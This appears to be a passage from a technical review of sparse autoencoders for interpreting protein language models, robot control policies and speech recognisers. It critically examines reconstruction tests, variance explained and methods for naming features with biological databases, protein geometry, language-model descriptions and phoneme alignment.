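Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the test to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. They replaced the activations of layer 18, halfway through the network, with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the prediction loss rose on 10,000 sequences not used to train the SAEs. With fewer than ten active features per residue, the loss rose by about 2.5 to 3.0. Guessing evenly among twenty amino acids gives a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0, so the model had lost most of its ability to predict. With more than 100 active features, the increase was close to zero.

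That held for TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but SAEs with an L1 penalty did worse at the same sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs divide the dictionary into nested groups and train the smallest group to reconstruct the activation alone, then the next larger group, and so on.

The same study tested a task further from the training objective. ESMFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from ESM-2's activations. It normally combines all the layers, so Parsan and colleagues removed every layer but the last and then replaced that one with its reconstruction. The typical error in the predicted positions of the backbone atoms, compared with experiment, was 2.9 ångströms with the original last layer and 3.2 with the reconstruction. Neighbouring residues in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart. With no activations, the error was 15.1 ångströms, which confirms that ESMFold cannot work from just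 the amino-acid sequence that it also receives.

These averages come from 17 of the 34 proteins in a standard test set. Parsan and colleagues left out sequences of more than 700 residues and proteins on which ESMFold was already wrong by more than 10 ångströms. The averages also don't show how much individual structures changed. The structures predicted with and without the SAE differed by 3.1 ångströms on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A distance cannot be negative, so a spread this wide suggests that most structures hardly moved and a few changed a great deal. The group takes the average difference to confirm that the SAE preserves structural information, but two predictions can be equally far from the truth and still disagree.

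A further test checked whether contacts between residues could still be inferred from the model. If changing one residue in the input strongly alters the model's prediction at another position, the two residues probably touch in the folded protein. On 50 proteins, contacts inferred this way were about as accurate with the reconstructions as with the original activations. To pass this test, an SAE must reproduce activations for a fixed input and also respond correctly when the input changes.

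### OpenVLA and π0.5

For robot policies, Jin and colleagues put the reconstruction into one layer at a time and ran each of 40 LIBERO tasks ten times.

| Network | Layer | Variance explained | Success without SAE | Success on the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
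| π0.5, backbone | 0 | 98.2% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| π0.5, backbone | 5 | 98.7% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| π0.5, backbone | 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5, backbone | 16 | 99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert | 0 | 99.7% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| π0.5, action expert | 5 | 99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert | 11 | 98.4% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert | 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

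The SAE at layer 16 of OpenVLA had the highest variance explained, but the policy never completed a task when run on its reconstruction. The SAE at the last layer of π0.5's action expert had one of the lowest values, yet using its reconstruction did not reduce the policy's performance. For π0.5's backbone, the result at layer 0 is much stronger evidence than the one at layer 16, because the expert reads from each backbone layer separately and has already received almost everything through earlier layers by layer 16.

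With three SAEs trained from different random starting points at layer 31, OpenVLA averaged 32 per cent success on a group of ten tasks where the unmodified policy reached 76 per cent, so the failure was not specific to one training run. Success also depends on where the SAE is inserted. On another group of tasks, it was 67 per cent when the SAE replaced the whole residual stream after layer 31, but 83 per cent when it replaced only the output of the layer's last component, leaving the rest of the stream intact.

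The features themselves also hold less information than the activations. Jin and colleagues averaged OpenVLA's features over each rollout and trained a classifier to predict from the averages whether the rollout had succeeded. It was right 79 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the group of tasks, compared with 89 to 98 per cent for a classifier trained on the original activations and about 50 per cent for guessing.

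### Why OpenVLA fails

Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenVLA's action tokens. A small error in an early layer can change which of the 256 bins scores highest for one of an action's seven tokens. The effects build up because each token influences the ones after it and each movement changes the next camera image.

Suppose the reconstruction changes only 1 per cent of tokens. The chance that all seven tokens of an action stay the same is then roughly 0.99⁷, or 93 per cent, but the chance that 100 actions in a row stay the same is roughly 0.99⁷⁰⁰, which is less than one in a thousand. In the failed rollouts, the robot typically barely moved. The camera image then stopped changing, so the policy received no new input that could get the robot moving again. Layer 31 may have done best because it is closest to the output, which leaves the fewest later layers to amplify an error.

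The best evidence for this account comes from a variant of the same policy. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) also found that the original OpenVLA never succeeded with an SAE at any layer except the last, although the SAEs explained 87 to 96 per cent of the variance. The same paper tested OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same language model and image encoder but outputs continuous values. With an SAE in place, it succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts, averaged over all 32 layers, compared with 95 per cent without one.

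The two versions also have very similar activations in the first half of the network. When Grant and colleagues gave both the same images, the average activations at layers 1 to 15 had a cosine similarity above 0.999, where 1 means the same direction. The original's early layers are therefore unlikely to be inherently harder to reconstruct. But OpenVLA-OFT also predicts eight successive actions at once and does not feed its own tokens back in, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bins.

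The bins may not be the only cause. A shift to the next bin changes the action by only 0.4 per cent of its range, and a continuous policy could just as easily make an error of that size. Bins make the error worse only if the reconstruction gives a distant bin the highest score. This can happen because the policy treats bins as separate tokens and picks the highest-scoring one regardless of distance. Measuring how far the chosen bins moved would show whether it does.

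Whisper also generates tokens one after another, yet its transcripts hardly changed. Its tokens are pieces of words, which are usually easy to tell apart in the audio. A transcription mistake also leaves the recording unchanged, whereas a robot's mistake changes what its camera records next. This suggests that discrete tokens are most easily disrupted when the options are close together and errors affect later inputs.

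Another possibility is that the SAEs at OpenVLA's deeper layers, where few features are live, mostly reproduce a few very large coordinates and miss what distinguishes one image from another. A policy given only those coordinates might well default to one common action, such as staying still.

### Reconstructing each token or the average

Grant and colleagues also tested whether a policy can work on an average over positions. They compared three kinds of SAE on five policies. A per-token SAE reconstructs each position separately. A mean-pooled SAE reconstructs the average over positions, and the researchers copied that reconstruction to every position. The third kind is a per-token SAE with an added temporal-contrastive loss, which rewards similar codes at consecutive time steps.

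Besides π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, the comparison included X-VLA, which controls several types of robot; SmolVLA, a small policy with 450 million parameters; and GR00T N1.5, a policy for humanoid robots. The SAEs had 64 active features and were eight times as wide as the activation. The table gives success on LIBERO tasks, averaged over every layer of the part that produces the actions.

| Policy | No SAE | Per-token | Mean-pooled | Temporal-contrastive |
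|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 90% | 81% | 3% | 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95% | 80% | 7% | 46% |
| X-VLA | 95% | 51% | 80% | 24% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 84% | 80% | 83% | 76% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 67% | 66% | 35% |

π0.5 collapses because its action expert has 50 positions, one for each successive action in a chunk, and averaging gives all 50 the same vector. The expert can then no longer distinguish the start of a movement from its end. The result held in every variation Grant and colleagues tried. With 32 or 128 active features instead of 64, the policy succeeded in 13 of 480 attempts with mean-pooled SAEs and in 314 with per-token SAEs.

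In the same experiment, the policy succeeded in 109 of 240 attempts when per-token SAEs used 32 active features, and in 205 of 240 when they used 128, almost exactly as often as the unmodified policy. The drop from 90 to 81 per cent in the table may therefore come mostly from allowing too few active features. Jin and colleagues lost almost nothing with an average of 64, but their BatchTopK SAEs can use more features on tokens that need them.

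The results for X-VLA and GR00T are less certain. The main comparison lists both as full-replacement results, but the paper's introduction says that these two policies tolerate averaging only with "residual write-back". In a separate test at single layers, full replacement with a mean-pooled SAE gave 3.3 per cent for X-VLA and 2.0 per cent for GR00T. Residual write-back raised these to 100 and 82 per cent, and raised OpenVLA-OFT from 0 to 73.3 per cent. There is no such result for π0.5. Until someone resolves the conflict, the main comparison is weak evidence that X-VLA and GR00T work on averaged activations.

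Grant and colleagues describe residual write-back as adding the SAE's edit to the original activations, and note that it makes no difference for per-token SAEs. A rule that fits both remarks is

x_new = x + (m̂ − m)

where m is the average over positions and m̂ its reconstruction. If each average contains only one position, m equals x and the rule becomes full replacement. With many positions, each keeps its own difference from the average. On this reading, the recovery shows that the policies need those differences, which bypass the SAE. It does not show that a mean-pooled SAE captures what the policy uses.

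SmolVLA's result has a different weakness. Because of how its code runs, the researchers replaced only the output of one component in each layer and left the rest of the residual stream unchanged. This made the test easier than it was for the other policies, but replacing that output could still hurt performance, since the temporal-contrastive SAE at the same place halved the success rate.

Averaging also hurts performance in π0.5's backbone. With mean-pooled SAEs, the success rate was zero at layers 0 to 12, 5 per cent at layer 13, and 60 to 85 per cent at layers 14 to 17. Grant and colleagues suggest that the late activations vary little between positions. A simpler explanation is that the expert has already taken input from most of the backbone's layers by then. Swann and colleagues' pooled features may still help to interpret the network, but at most layers their reconstructions probably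 cannot replace the activations.

The temporal-contrastive loss lowered success on all five policies compared with ordinary per-token SAEs. In π0.5, the cosine similarity between codes at consecutive time steps rose from 0.86 to 0.997, so the code hardly changed from one step to the next. A robot has to react at the moment its gripper reaches the object, so features this smooth may suit it poorly. Grant and colleagues used the strength recommended for text models and did not try weaker settings. The SAEs for OpenVLA-OFT were also trained on much less data than the others, which may explain part of that policy's large drop.

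### What variance explained can certify

Variance explained compares the squared error with the total variation of the activations:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ total variance)

The fraction of variance explained gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not the later layers use them. Suppose an activation has two coordinates with variances of 999 and 1, and the later layers use only the second. An SAE that reproduces the first exactly and always returns the average for the second explains 99.9 per cent of the variance, but the network's output no longer depends on its input. An SAE that reproduces the second exactly but captures only half the variance of the first explains about 50 per cent, and the output stays the same.

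Reconstruction error was also a poor guide to task success in the robot policies. Per-token SAEs on X-VLA had an average error of only 0.8 per cent of the variance, yet success fell from 95 to 51 per cent. On OpenVLA-OFT the error was nine times as large, but success fell only to 80 per cent. On GR00T, the temporal-contrastive loss reduced the error from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent but also reduced success.

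Variance explained also depends on which vectors it covers. Grant and colleagues report more than 95 per cent for the mean-pooled SAEs whose reconstructions made π0.5 fail. The figure could be this high if the reconstruction is compared with the averaged vector, because differences between positions then do not count as errors. Leaving out the empty positions in π0.5's backbone lowered the variance explained, yet the policy worked at every layer tested. A value computed on stored rollouts also does not cover the unfamiliar situations that a robot enters after its first mistake.

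Variance explained is useful for comparing SAEs of the same design on the same layer and data, and a low value is a good reason to look for missing information. But even a high value doesn't establish that the network still works on the reconstruction, so researchers have to run it on tasks that depend on the information that may be missing. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts on one group of LIBERO tasks and 12 per cent on another. An SAE that erased the instruction could therefore pass a test on the first group but would probably fail one on the second.

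## Naming features in protein models with biological databases

An SAE's features are only numbered directions, even when the network works on the SAE's reconstructions. To name a feature, researchers look for what its activating inputs have in common. With proteins, they can compare features with databases where biologists have recorded what individual residues do. They usually use Swiss-Prot, the manually curated part of the protein database UniProt. Its entries mark, for example, the residues that bind a metal, the stretches that cross a membrane, and the boundaries of each domain, a part of the chain that folds and often functions as a unit.

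### Matching features to labels

Simon and Zou ran ESM-2 and their SAEs on 50,000 random Swiss-Prot proteins. They divided each feature's values by the highest value it reached, so that every feature ran from 0 to 1. They then counted a feature as on wherever it exceeded a threshold, trying 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and compared those residues with the residues that carry each of 433 labels. A label qualified if it occurred in more than 10 domains or on more than 1,500 residues. The score for a feature and a label was

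precision = labelled residues where the feature is on ÷ all residues where it is on

recall = labelled domains where the feature is on at least once ÷ all labelled domains

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and they kept the threshold that gave the highest F1.

Testing 10,240 features against 433 labels at five thresholds requires about 22 million comparisons per layer, and some will score well by luck. Simon and Zou therefore split the proteins into two halves and required an F1 above 0.5 on both. The split was random, so closely related proteins could end up in different halves.

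They also used the labels to choose which SAEs to analyse. For each layer, they trained 20 SAEs with different settings and kept the one whose best features matched the Swiss-Prot labels most closely on average. The results therefore describe SAEs that were selected for agreeing with Swiss-Prot.

### Why recall is counted per domain

Precision counts residues, but recall counts domains. The reason is clearest in a feature that activates at two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. On the 45 tyrosine recombinases in the test half, it was never on outside the labelled domain, so its precision was 1. But the domain is long, and two residues are only 1.1 per cent of it. Counted per residue, recall is 0.011 and

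F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.011 ÷ 1.011 ≈ 0.02

By that score, the feature is almost unrelated to tyrosine recombinases, even though it detects every one of them. When recall is counted per domain, both recall and F1 are 1.0.

The correction is reasonable, because Swiss-Prot marks the whole domain even if the network responds only to its most informative residues. But it makes the label a poor description of what the feature marks, since a feature that activates at only two positions and one that covers the whole domain could both score 1.0 and receive the same name. A high score shows that the feature identifies the domain, but not that it represents the domain's shape, its boundaries or the reaction it carries out.

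The rule can also give a high score to a feature that has learned nothing, if the label is common enough. Suppose a label covers 40 per cent of all residues, in stretches of 50, and a feature is on at a random 10 per cent of residues. Its precision is 0.4. It is on at least once in almost every stretch, since the chance of missing all 50 residues is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Its F1 is 0.57, enough for a match, whereas per-residue recall would give an F1 of 0.16. For a label that covers 1 per cent of residues, the same feature scores only 0.02. Chance matches are unlikely to explain the results, because most labels in Swiss-Prot are much closer to the second case, and SAEs trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights matched none of the 433 labels.

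Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same scoring rule. For PairSAE, Migliorini and colleagues reported per-residue F1, which is stricter for long domains.

### Features and neurons

The counts of up to 2,548 matched features and 46 matched neurons per layer come from the 2024 preprint. The version later published in *Nature Methods* may give different figures.

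The count of features includes many near-duplicates. For example, three features counted as matches for the barrel-shaped domain of TonB-dependent receptors, which bring nutrients into bacteria. One was specific to that domain and scored 0.998. The other two also activated on other barrel-shaped proteins and scored 0.793 and 0.611. The preprint's methods section also describes counting feature-label pairs, so a feature with two labels may count twice.

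The comparison puts neurons at some disadvantage. Simon and Zou rescaled each neuron's values to run from 0 to 1, then applied the same thresholds they used for SAE features. Thresholds suit features, which are zero most of the time, but a neuron may normally be in the middle of its range and carry information by dropping below its usual value, which these thresholds would miss. Even so, the disadvantage would have to be very large to explain why single neurons matched only 15 different labels, including the tyrosine recombinase domain, while features matched 143.

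A match also doesn't show why a feature responds. Disulfide bonds, for example, form between residues of the amino acid cysteine, so a feature that matches the label "disulfide bond" may get part of its score by responding to cysteine. *Structure, Not Sequence*, a study of the folding program ESMFold, makes the same point about highly selective features in general and checks whether they merely track residue types.

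### Families and functions

Many features seem to identify families of related proteins. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ESM-2 in a project called InterProt. They found some features that activate across many kinds of protein and others that are specific to one family.

Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, studied vectors for whole proteins and single residues. Besides SAEs, they used transcoders, which also use a sparse code but predict a network component's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. According to MIT News, the features most often encoded protein family and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

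*RumiFold* (2026), a study that teaches a text model to fold proteins, trained a comparison SAE on the activations of ESM-C, a newer protein language model. Like the tyrosine recombinase feature, most of the features it could label identified a family or domain and were active at only a few residues of each member.

Database labels make it hard to tell whether a feature represents a protein's family or its function, because related proteins usually have similar functions. If every labelled kinase in the test set descends from a common ancestor, a feature for kinase activity and a feature for that ancestry will activate on the same proteins. Telling them apart requires unrelated proteins that perform the same function, or relatives that have lost it.

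### Model size

Parsan and colleagues applied the InterPLM scoring method to two versions of ESM-2, with 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Each SAE had 20,480 features, with 100 active at once. The table shows how many of 476 Swiss-Prot labels had at least one feature with an F1 above 0.5.

| Type of label | Number of labels | 8 million, TopK | 8 million, Matryoshka | 3 billion, TopK | 3 billion, Matryoshka |
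|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 72 | 50 | 195 | 193 |
| Regions | 55 | 13 | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| Short motifs | 37 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| All labels | 476 | 95 | 72 | 233 | 233 |

The larger model matched 49 per cent of the labels, and the smaller one 15 to 20 per cent. In the larger model, the type of SAE made no difference to the total.

Domains account for almost 90 per cent of the gain with either type of SAE. A larger model may have learned to recognise more families. The scoring rule also favours domains, because a feature has 200 chances to hit a domain of 200 residues but only five to hit a motif of five. If the feature also activates on a few residues beside the motif, its precision falls sharply.

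Part of the gap may come from the SAEs. The smaller model's activations have 320 coordinates and the larger model's have 2,560, so the same dictionary is 64 times as wide as the smaller model's activations but only 8 times as wide as the larger model's. Using 100 active features to describe 320 numbers is also not very sparse. Simon and Zou matched up to 143 of their 433 labels, or 33 per cent, on the same 8-million-parameter model, after choosing the best of 20 SAEs per layer. Their labels and proteins were not identical to those of Parsan and colleagues, but their higher match rate suggests that a better-suited SAE would narrow the gap, though probably not close it, since 33 per cent is still well below 49 per cent. Two model sizes are too few to tell whether the number of matches keeps rising in still larger models.

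### Descriptions by language models

Swiss-Prot labels covered less than 20 per cent of features across the layers of ESM-2. To describe more of them, Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, on 1,200 randomly chosen features. For each feature, they gave Claude a table of about 40 proteins with different levels of activation, including some with none. The table listed the positions and amino acids where the feature was active, along with Swiss-Prot information such as each protein's name, family and function. Claude then described what activates the feature.

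To test a description, they gave Claude the description and the database entries of other proteins, and asked it to predict the feature's highest activation in each protein. The median correlation between predicted and real values was 0.72, so for a typical feature the predictions account for about half of the variation. The best example they list, a feature for a conserved motif in Nudix enzymes, reached 0.98.

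This tests which proteins activate a feature, not which residues do. Claude had the name and family of each protein, so a description that named the right family could score well even if the feature responded to a single glycine in that family's proteins. The test proteins also covered the range of activations fairly evenly, whereas in an ordinary sample most proteins would not activate a specialised feature at all. Simon and Zou left out features that too few proteins activated strongly, so the result provides little evidence about the rarest ones.

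A much larger set of descriptions exists for ESM-C (which its developers write as ESMC). The research organisation Biohub released a version with 6 billion parameters in 2026, together with SAEs and a preprint by Candido and colleagues. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* lists SAEs for every layer. For one layer of each model, it lists several dictionary sizes, from 8,192 to 131,072 features, with 16 to 512 features active at a time. The most closely studied SAE has 16,384 features, with 64 active per residue, and takes its input from layer 60, about three quarters of the way through the network. The developers chose that depth because activations there were often the most useful for other tasks.

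Dictionary size also affects the names. In Biohub's example, a small dictionary has one feature for all metal-binding sites, which a larger one might split into features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. The number of named features therefore depends partly on how finely the SAE divides such categories.

In Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, a pipeline of AI agents described each feature by relating it to known biology in protein databases. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* that the agents used GPT-5 and sorted all 16,384 features into 14 categories. The two largest were structural motifs (3,096 features) and ligand-binding sites, where a protein binds another molecule (2,984). Only 1,189 fell under catalytic function and 269 under sequence motifs.

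By contrast, *RumiFold* found a database label for only 21.3 per cent of the features in its own SAE on ESM-C, which also had 16,384 features and 64 active at once. The two results are compatible because a language model can describe any feature, however loosely its examples are related, while a database label has to reach a minimum score. The category counts summarise the agents' descriptions, each of which still needs to be tested on proteins that the agents did not see.

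Biohub uses the features to organise an atlas of 6.8 billion proteins, and offers a weighting that makes rare features count for more. The weighting divides a feature's activation by its maximum and multiplies the result by log(N/f), where N is the number of proteins and f the number that activate the feature. If two features are active at the same fraction of their maximums, one found in one protein in a thousand counts ten times as much as one found in half of all proteins. This helps show what is distinctive about a protein, but it also ranks family-specific features at the top and general ones, such as those for common structures, at the bottom.

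### Putting the labels into training

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, decide the names before training instead of looking for them afterwards. They object that ordinary features often mix several biological concepts. Their SAE reserves one feature for each of a list of concepts and leaves the rest of the dictionary free. The loss has three terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ L_labels + λ₂ L_rules

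The second term trains a simple classifier to predict from the activation x which concepts apply. Each reserved feature takes its encoder direction from this classifier. Training on the reconstruction error can change the encoder vector's length but not its direction, so the feature keeps the meaning the labels gave it.

The third term uses relations between concepts recorded by biologists. For example, every zinc-binding protein is by definition a metal-binding protein, so training pushes the directions for the two concepts into an arrangement that reflects this. Other rules deal with combinations of concepts and with relations such as "part of".

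In early attempts, the SAE mostly used its free features rather than the reserved ones. Liu and colleagues therefore activate a reserved feature whenever the classifier gives its concept a probability above 0.5, and raise it to at least the average strength of the free features. They report that ProtSAE's features are better than those of ordinary SAEs at matching biological concepts and predicting protein function, with little loss in reconstruction.

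The features match better partly because labels of the same kind shaped them. The match shows that a classifier can read these concepts from the activations, but it is no longer evidence that the network itself separates them this way. The positions where the features activate are better evidence. In examples from Liu and colleagues, features for zinc and manganese binding were strongest near the residues that bind the metal. The labels apply only to whole proteins, so this positional information probably comes from the network's activations.

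### Features that no database covers

The main objection to this matching is that it rewards features for agreeing with what biologists have already recorded. A feature for an undiscovered binding site would count as a failure, just like a feature that responds to nothing in particular. This is especially serious for short functional motifs, which take much laboratory work to establish. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of such motifs in plants, animals and other eukaryotes had only about 350 entries in 2025. In the comparison of model sizes, 256 of the 476 labels were domains and only 37 were motifs, so a model that improved mainly at motifs would have shown little overall gain.

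Some features that match no label still correspond to known biology. Simon and Zou describe three that activated most strongly at particular sites in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. They identified this group from the proteins that activated the features and from Claude's descriptions. Across features, the accuracy of Claude's descriptions barely correlated (0.11) with how well the features matched Swiss-Prot labels, so a feature without a good label can still have a predictable meaning. This only partly answers the objection, because Claude's information also came from Swiss-Prot, as names and free text.

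Adding more databases is an obvious remedy, but it seems unlikely to provide labels for most features soon. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, use more than 20 sources of annotation and also check whether the regions that activate a feature have similar structures. *RumiFold* used 9,276 labels, more than 20 times as many as InterPLM, and still left almost four fifths of ESM-C's features unlabelled. The two results are only roughly comparable, because the model, the SAE and the matching rules all differ. Missing database entries also count against a feature, so the true share of features that match a label is probably higher. Researchers often have to interpret the unlabelled features by inspecting examples by hand. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*,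 a study of small antibody fragments, reports that working out what a feature means still relies heavily on experts.

In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) use the shape of the protein chain instead of curated labels. They took predicted structures from the AlphaFold database and described the 21 residues around each position with 44 numbers, such as how sharply the chain bends and twists and how many other residues lie close by. A few of the numbers describe the mix of amino acids. For each feature of an SAE on the smallest ESM-2, they then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature is active.

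In layer 4, this worked better than chance for 93 per cent of features, compared with 61 per cent for labels from InterPro, a database that combines several collections of protein families and domains. Beating chance is a weak test, though, because position in the chain alone did so for 79 per cent of features, and few people would accept "near the start of the protein" as an explanation of most features.

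Geometry explains a minority of features well and correlates only weakly with most of the others. Setlur and colleagues measured the strength of its predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0.01 for guessing, because a feature is on at only about 1 per cent of residues. Among the features that geometry predicted better than chance in layer 4, 82 per cent scored below 0.3 and only 6 per cent above 0.6. In layers 2 and 6, fewer than 2 per cent scored above 0.6.

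Geometry also helped separate features with the same label. Four features in layer 4 all matched the InterPro label for an ATPase domain found in histidine kinases, but their geometric descriptions showed that each was active in a different part of the domain, such as one end of a group of helices or the links between two groups. Setlur and colleagues report that geometry could distinguish features with the same label in 59 to 78 per cent of the cases they tested, depending on the layer. They count two features as distinguishable if their classifiers rely on sufficiently different measurements. Since many of the measurements are related, two classifiers could differ in this way even when the features are alike. Training two classifiers on the same feature would show how often that happens.

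Setlur and colleagues tested the objection more directly on proteins that databases hardly cover. They applied their classifiers, without retraining, to 50,000 protein families known only from DNA in environmental samples. In layer 6, 91 per cent of the features were active somewhere in these proteins, but the classifiers predicted where a feature was active well, with a median score above 0.5, for only 420 of the 10,240 features. At least one such prediction succeeded in 16 per cent of the families. Some features therefore mark the same local shape in unannotated proteins, though most geometric descriptions do not carry over this well.

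The geometric labels have their own circularity, as Setlur and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the structures are AlphaFold predictions, and AlphaFold and ESM-2 both learned from evolutionary patterns in protein sequences. A feature and a predicted shape may therefore agree because both reflect the same protein family. A small check using experimentally determined structures reduces this worry but does not remove it. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) also cautions that even a very selective feature may play no part in the network's computation.

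Laboratory measurements provide evidence from outside the databases. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* first named features by their match with labels such as "kinase domain" and "ATP binding site". For each mutation that replaces one amino acid with another, it then counted the positions where a named feature was less active than in the normal protein. Mutations that affected more positions also caused a greater loss of function in experiments that measure the effects of many mutations. These measurements were not used to train the SAEs or name the features, so the agreement is good evidence that the named features track something that matters for function. Repeating the count with unnamed features would test whether the names add anything. If unnamed features predicted the damage equally well, that would show that harmful mutations disturb the network's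 activations in general, and the unlabelled part of the dictionary would deserve as much attention as the labelled part.

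## Naming features in speech recognisers

Few recordings come with a label for every 20-millisecond frame, whereas Swiss-Prot often records what single residues do. But anyone can listen to a recording, so researchers combine listening with several automatic methods. The kind of feature they find depends a good deal on the method.

### Listening and averaging spectrograms

The simplest way to name a feature is to listen to the recordings on which it is strongest. Sadov did this in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* (2024) with the encoder of Whisper tiny, the smallest model in the family. The SAE had only 200 features for activations of 384 coordinates, and its features tended to respond to groups of similar sounds, such as "ch" and "sh". One feature was active at the boundaries between words, even where the speaker did not pause. Another seemed to stand for "th", and turning it down removed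 "th" from several places in the transcript. Sadov also found a neuron that reached both its highest and its lowest values on the sound "m", which an SAE feature cannot do because it is never negative.

Averaging spectrograms is useful for identifying features that respond to events that unfold the same way each time. Aparin and colleagues averaged the spectrograms of one-second windows centred on the frames where a feature was active. Whatever the windows have in common remains visible, and the rest blurs. If a feature marks the start of speech, the average is quiet on the left and loud on the right. They found one such feature in layer 11 of HuBERT, and another for the end of speech. Vowels are harder to recognise this way because their energy lies at different frequencies in different voices.

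### Matching frames with phonemes

A phoneme is a speech sound that distinguishes one word from another, such as the "b" in "bat". A forced aligner is a program that uses a recording and its transcript to work out when the speaker says each phoneme. Aparin and colleagues used forced alignment on 1,000 recordings of people reading English aloud. They labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme filled more than half of the frames in which the feature was active. They then tested the labels on the last encoder layer of each model, again with 1,000 recordings from the same collection. The accuracy was 0.92 for Whisper-small and 0.89 for HuBERT-base.

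These figures look better than they are, because a frame counted as correct if any active feature had the right label. English has about 40 phonemes. Suppose they are all equally common, and m labelled features are on in a frame, with labels that have nothing to do with the sound. The chance that at least one label is right is

1 − (39/40)ᵐ

The score expected by chance is 22 per cent for 10 features, 40 per cent for 20 and 72 per cent for 50. The SAEs average 50 active features per frame. The number of labels per frame is probably lower, since some features have no label and a threshold decides which features count as active, but chance could still account for a large part of the score.

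The labels are better than random, because a feature gets a label only if that label is right more than half the time. But features that barely meet this rule would be enough to reach the reported accuracy. If each active label is right half the time, independently of the others, at least one of four will be right in 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 per cent, of frames. The right phoneme is nearly always among the labels, but the score does not show that anyone could tell which label is right, because a frame with one right label and three wrong ones still counts as a success.

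Rare features are also a problem. A feature that is active only once, for a few neighbouring frames, will usually get a label automatically because all those frames belong to the same phoneme. A stricter test would use a vote among the features to predict a single phoneme for each frame, and repeating it with shuffled labels would give the true chance level.

Other evidence for phoneme features does not depend on this score. Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, trained an SAE on the final layer of HuBERT and found that a small group of the SAE's most variable features consistently coincided with phonetic events. Aparin and colleagues found that one or two features were enough to tell one spoken vowel from the others. But one or two of HuBERT's original coordinates did equally well, so this result doesn't show that the SAE made vowels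 easier to find.

### Searching by label

Many recordings have a label for the whole clip, such as "laughter" or "sneezing". Aparin and colleagues took every feature that was active on clips with a given label and tested it as a detector for that label at a range of thresholds. They accepted a feature if its F1 exceeded 0.5 at any threshold. The clips came from a reference set of 1,000 recordings of read speech, expressive speech and everyday sounds.

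Features for laughter appeared in layers 1 to 6 of HuBERT and in layers 1, 6 and 9 of Whisper. Features for sighs and sneezes appeared across layers 1 to 7 of both models. HuBERT also had features for whispering in layers 1 to 5, and the best of these, in layer 4, had an F1 of 0.6. A detector with that score might miss four in ten whispered clips and be wrong about four in ten of the clips it picks out. The feature is clearly related to whispering, but "whispering" is only a rough name for it.

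Even 0.6 may be an overestimate, because it is the best result among thousands of features, each tried at many thresholds. Simon and Zou checked their protein results on separate data, but Aparin and colleagues describe no such check.

The search found no reliable feature for breathing or animal sounds, and Aparin and colleagues suggest that the models represent these with many features together. The labels may also be too broad. A dog's bark sounds little like a bird's song, so a good feature for barking would be a poor detector of "animal sounds".

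### Captions from other models

Captioning can name features that have no existing label. Aparin and colleagues took the frames where a feature's activation exceeded 0.1 and joined them into two-second clips. A captioning model described the clips, and GPT-4o mini condensed the captions into one description. This produced names such as "ringing alarms", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", which were absent from the datasets' labels.

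The captioning model failed on the details of speech. It described a feature that was active on the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking". It was trained mostly on music and everyday sounds, so it had little training in describing phonemes. The clips were also unnatural. Each two-second clip holds 100 frames, so a clip for a vowel feature joins many fragments of different people making the same sound, and the captioning model may describe the result as a conversation. The test recordings were mostly speech, and even weak activations on speech could outweigh a feature's stronger response to a rarer sound. "Speech" was the most common kind of description for both models, but this is partly a result of the method.

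In *AR&D*, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound as well as text, and named the features by captioning whole clips rather than joined-up fragments. For each feature, they scored every clip by the feature's average strength multiplied by the share of the clip in which it was active. One model captioned the four highest-scoring clips, and another summarised what the captions had in common. Experts listened to the clips for 50 of these names and rated how well the names fitted. The ratings averaged 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for names of single neurons.

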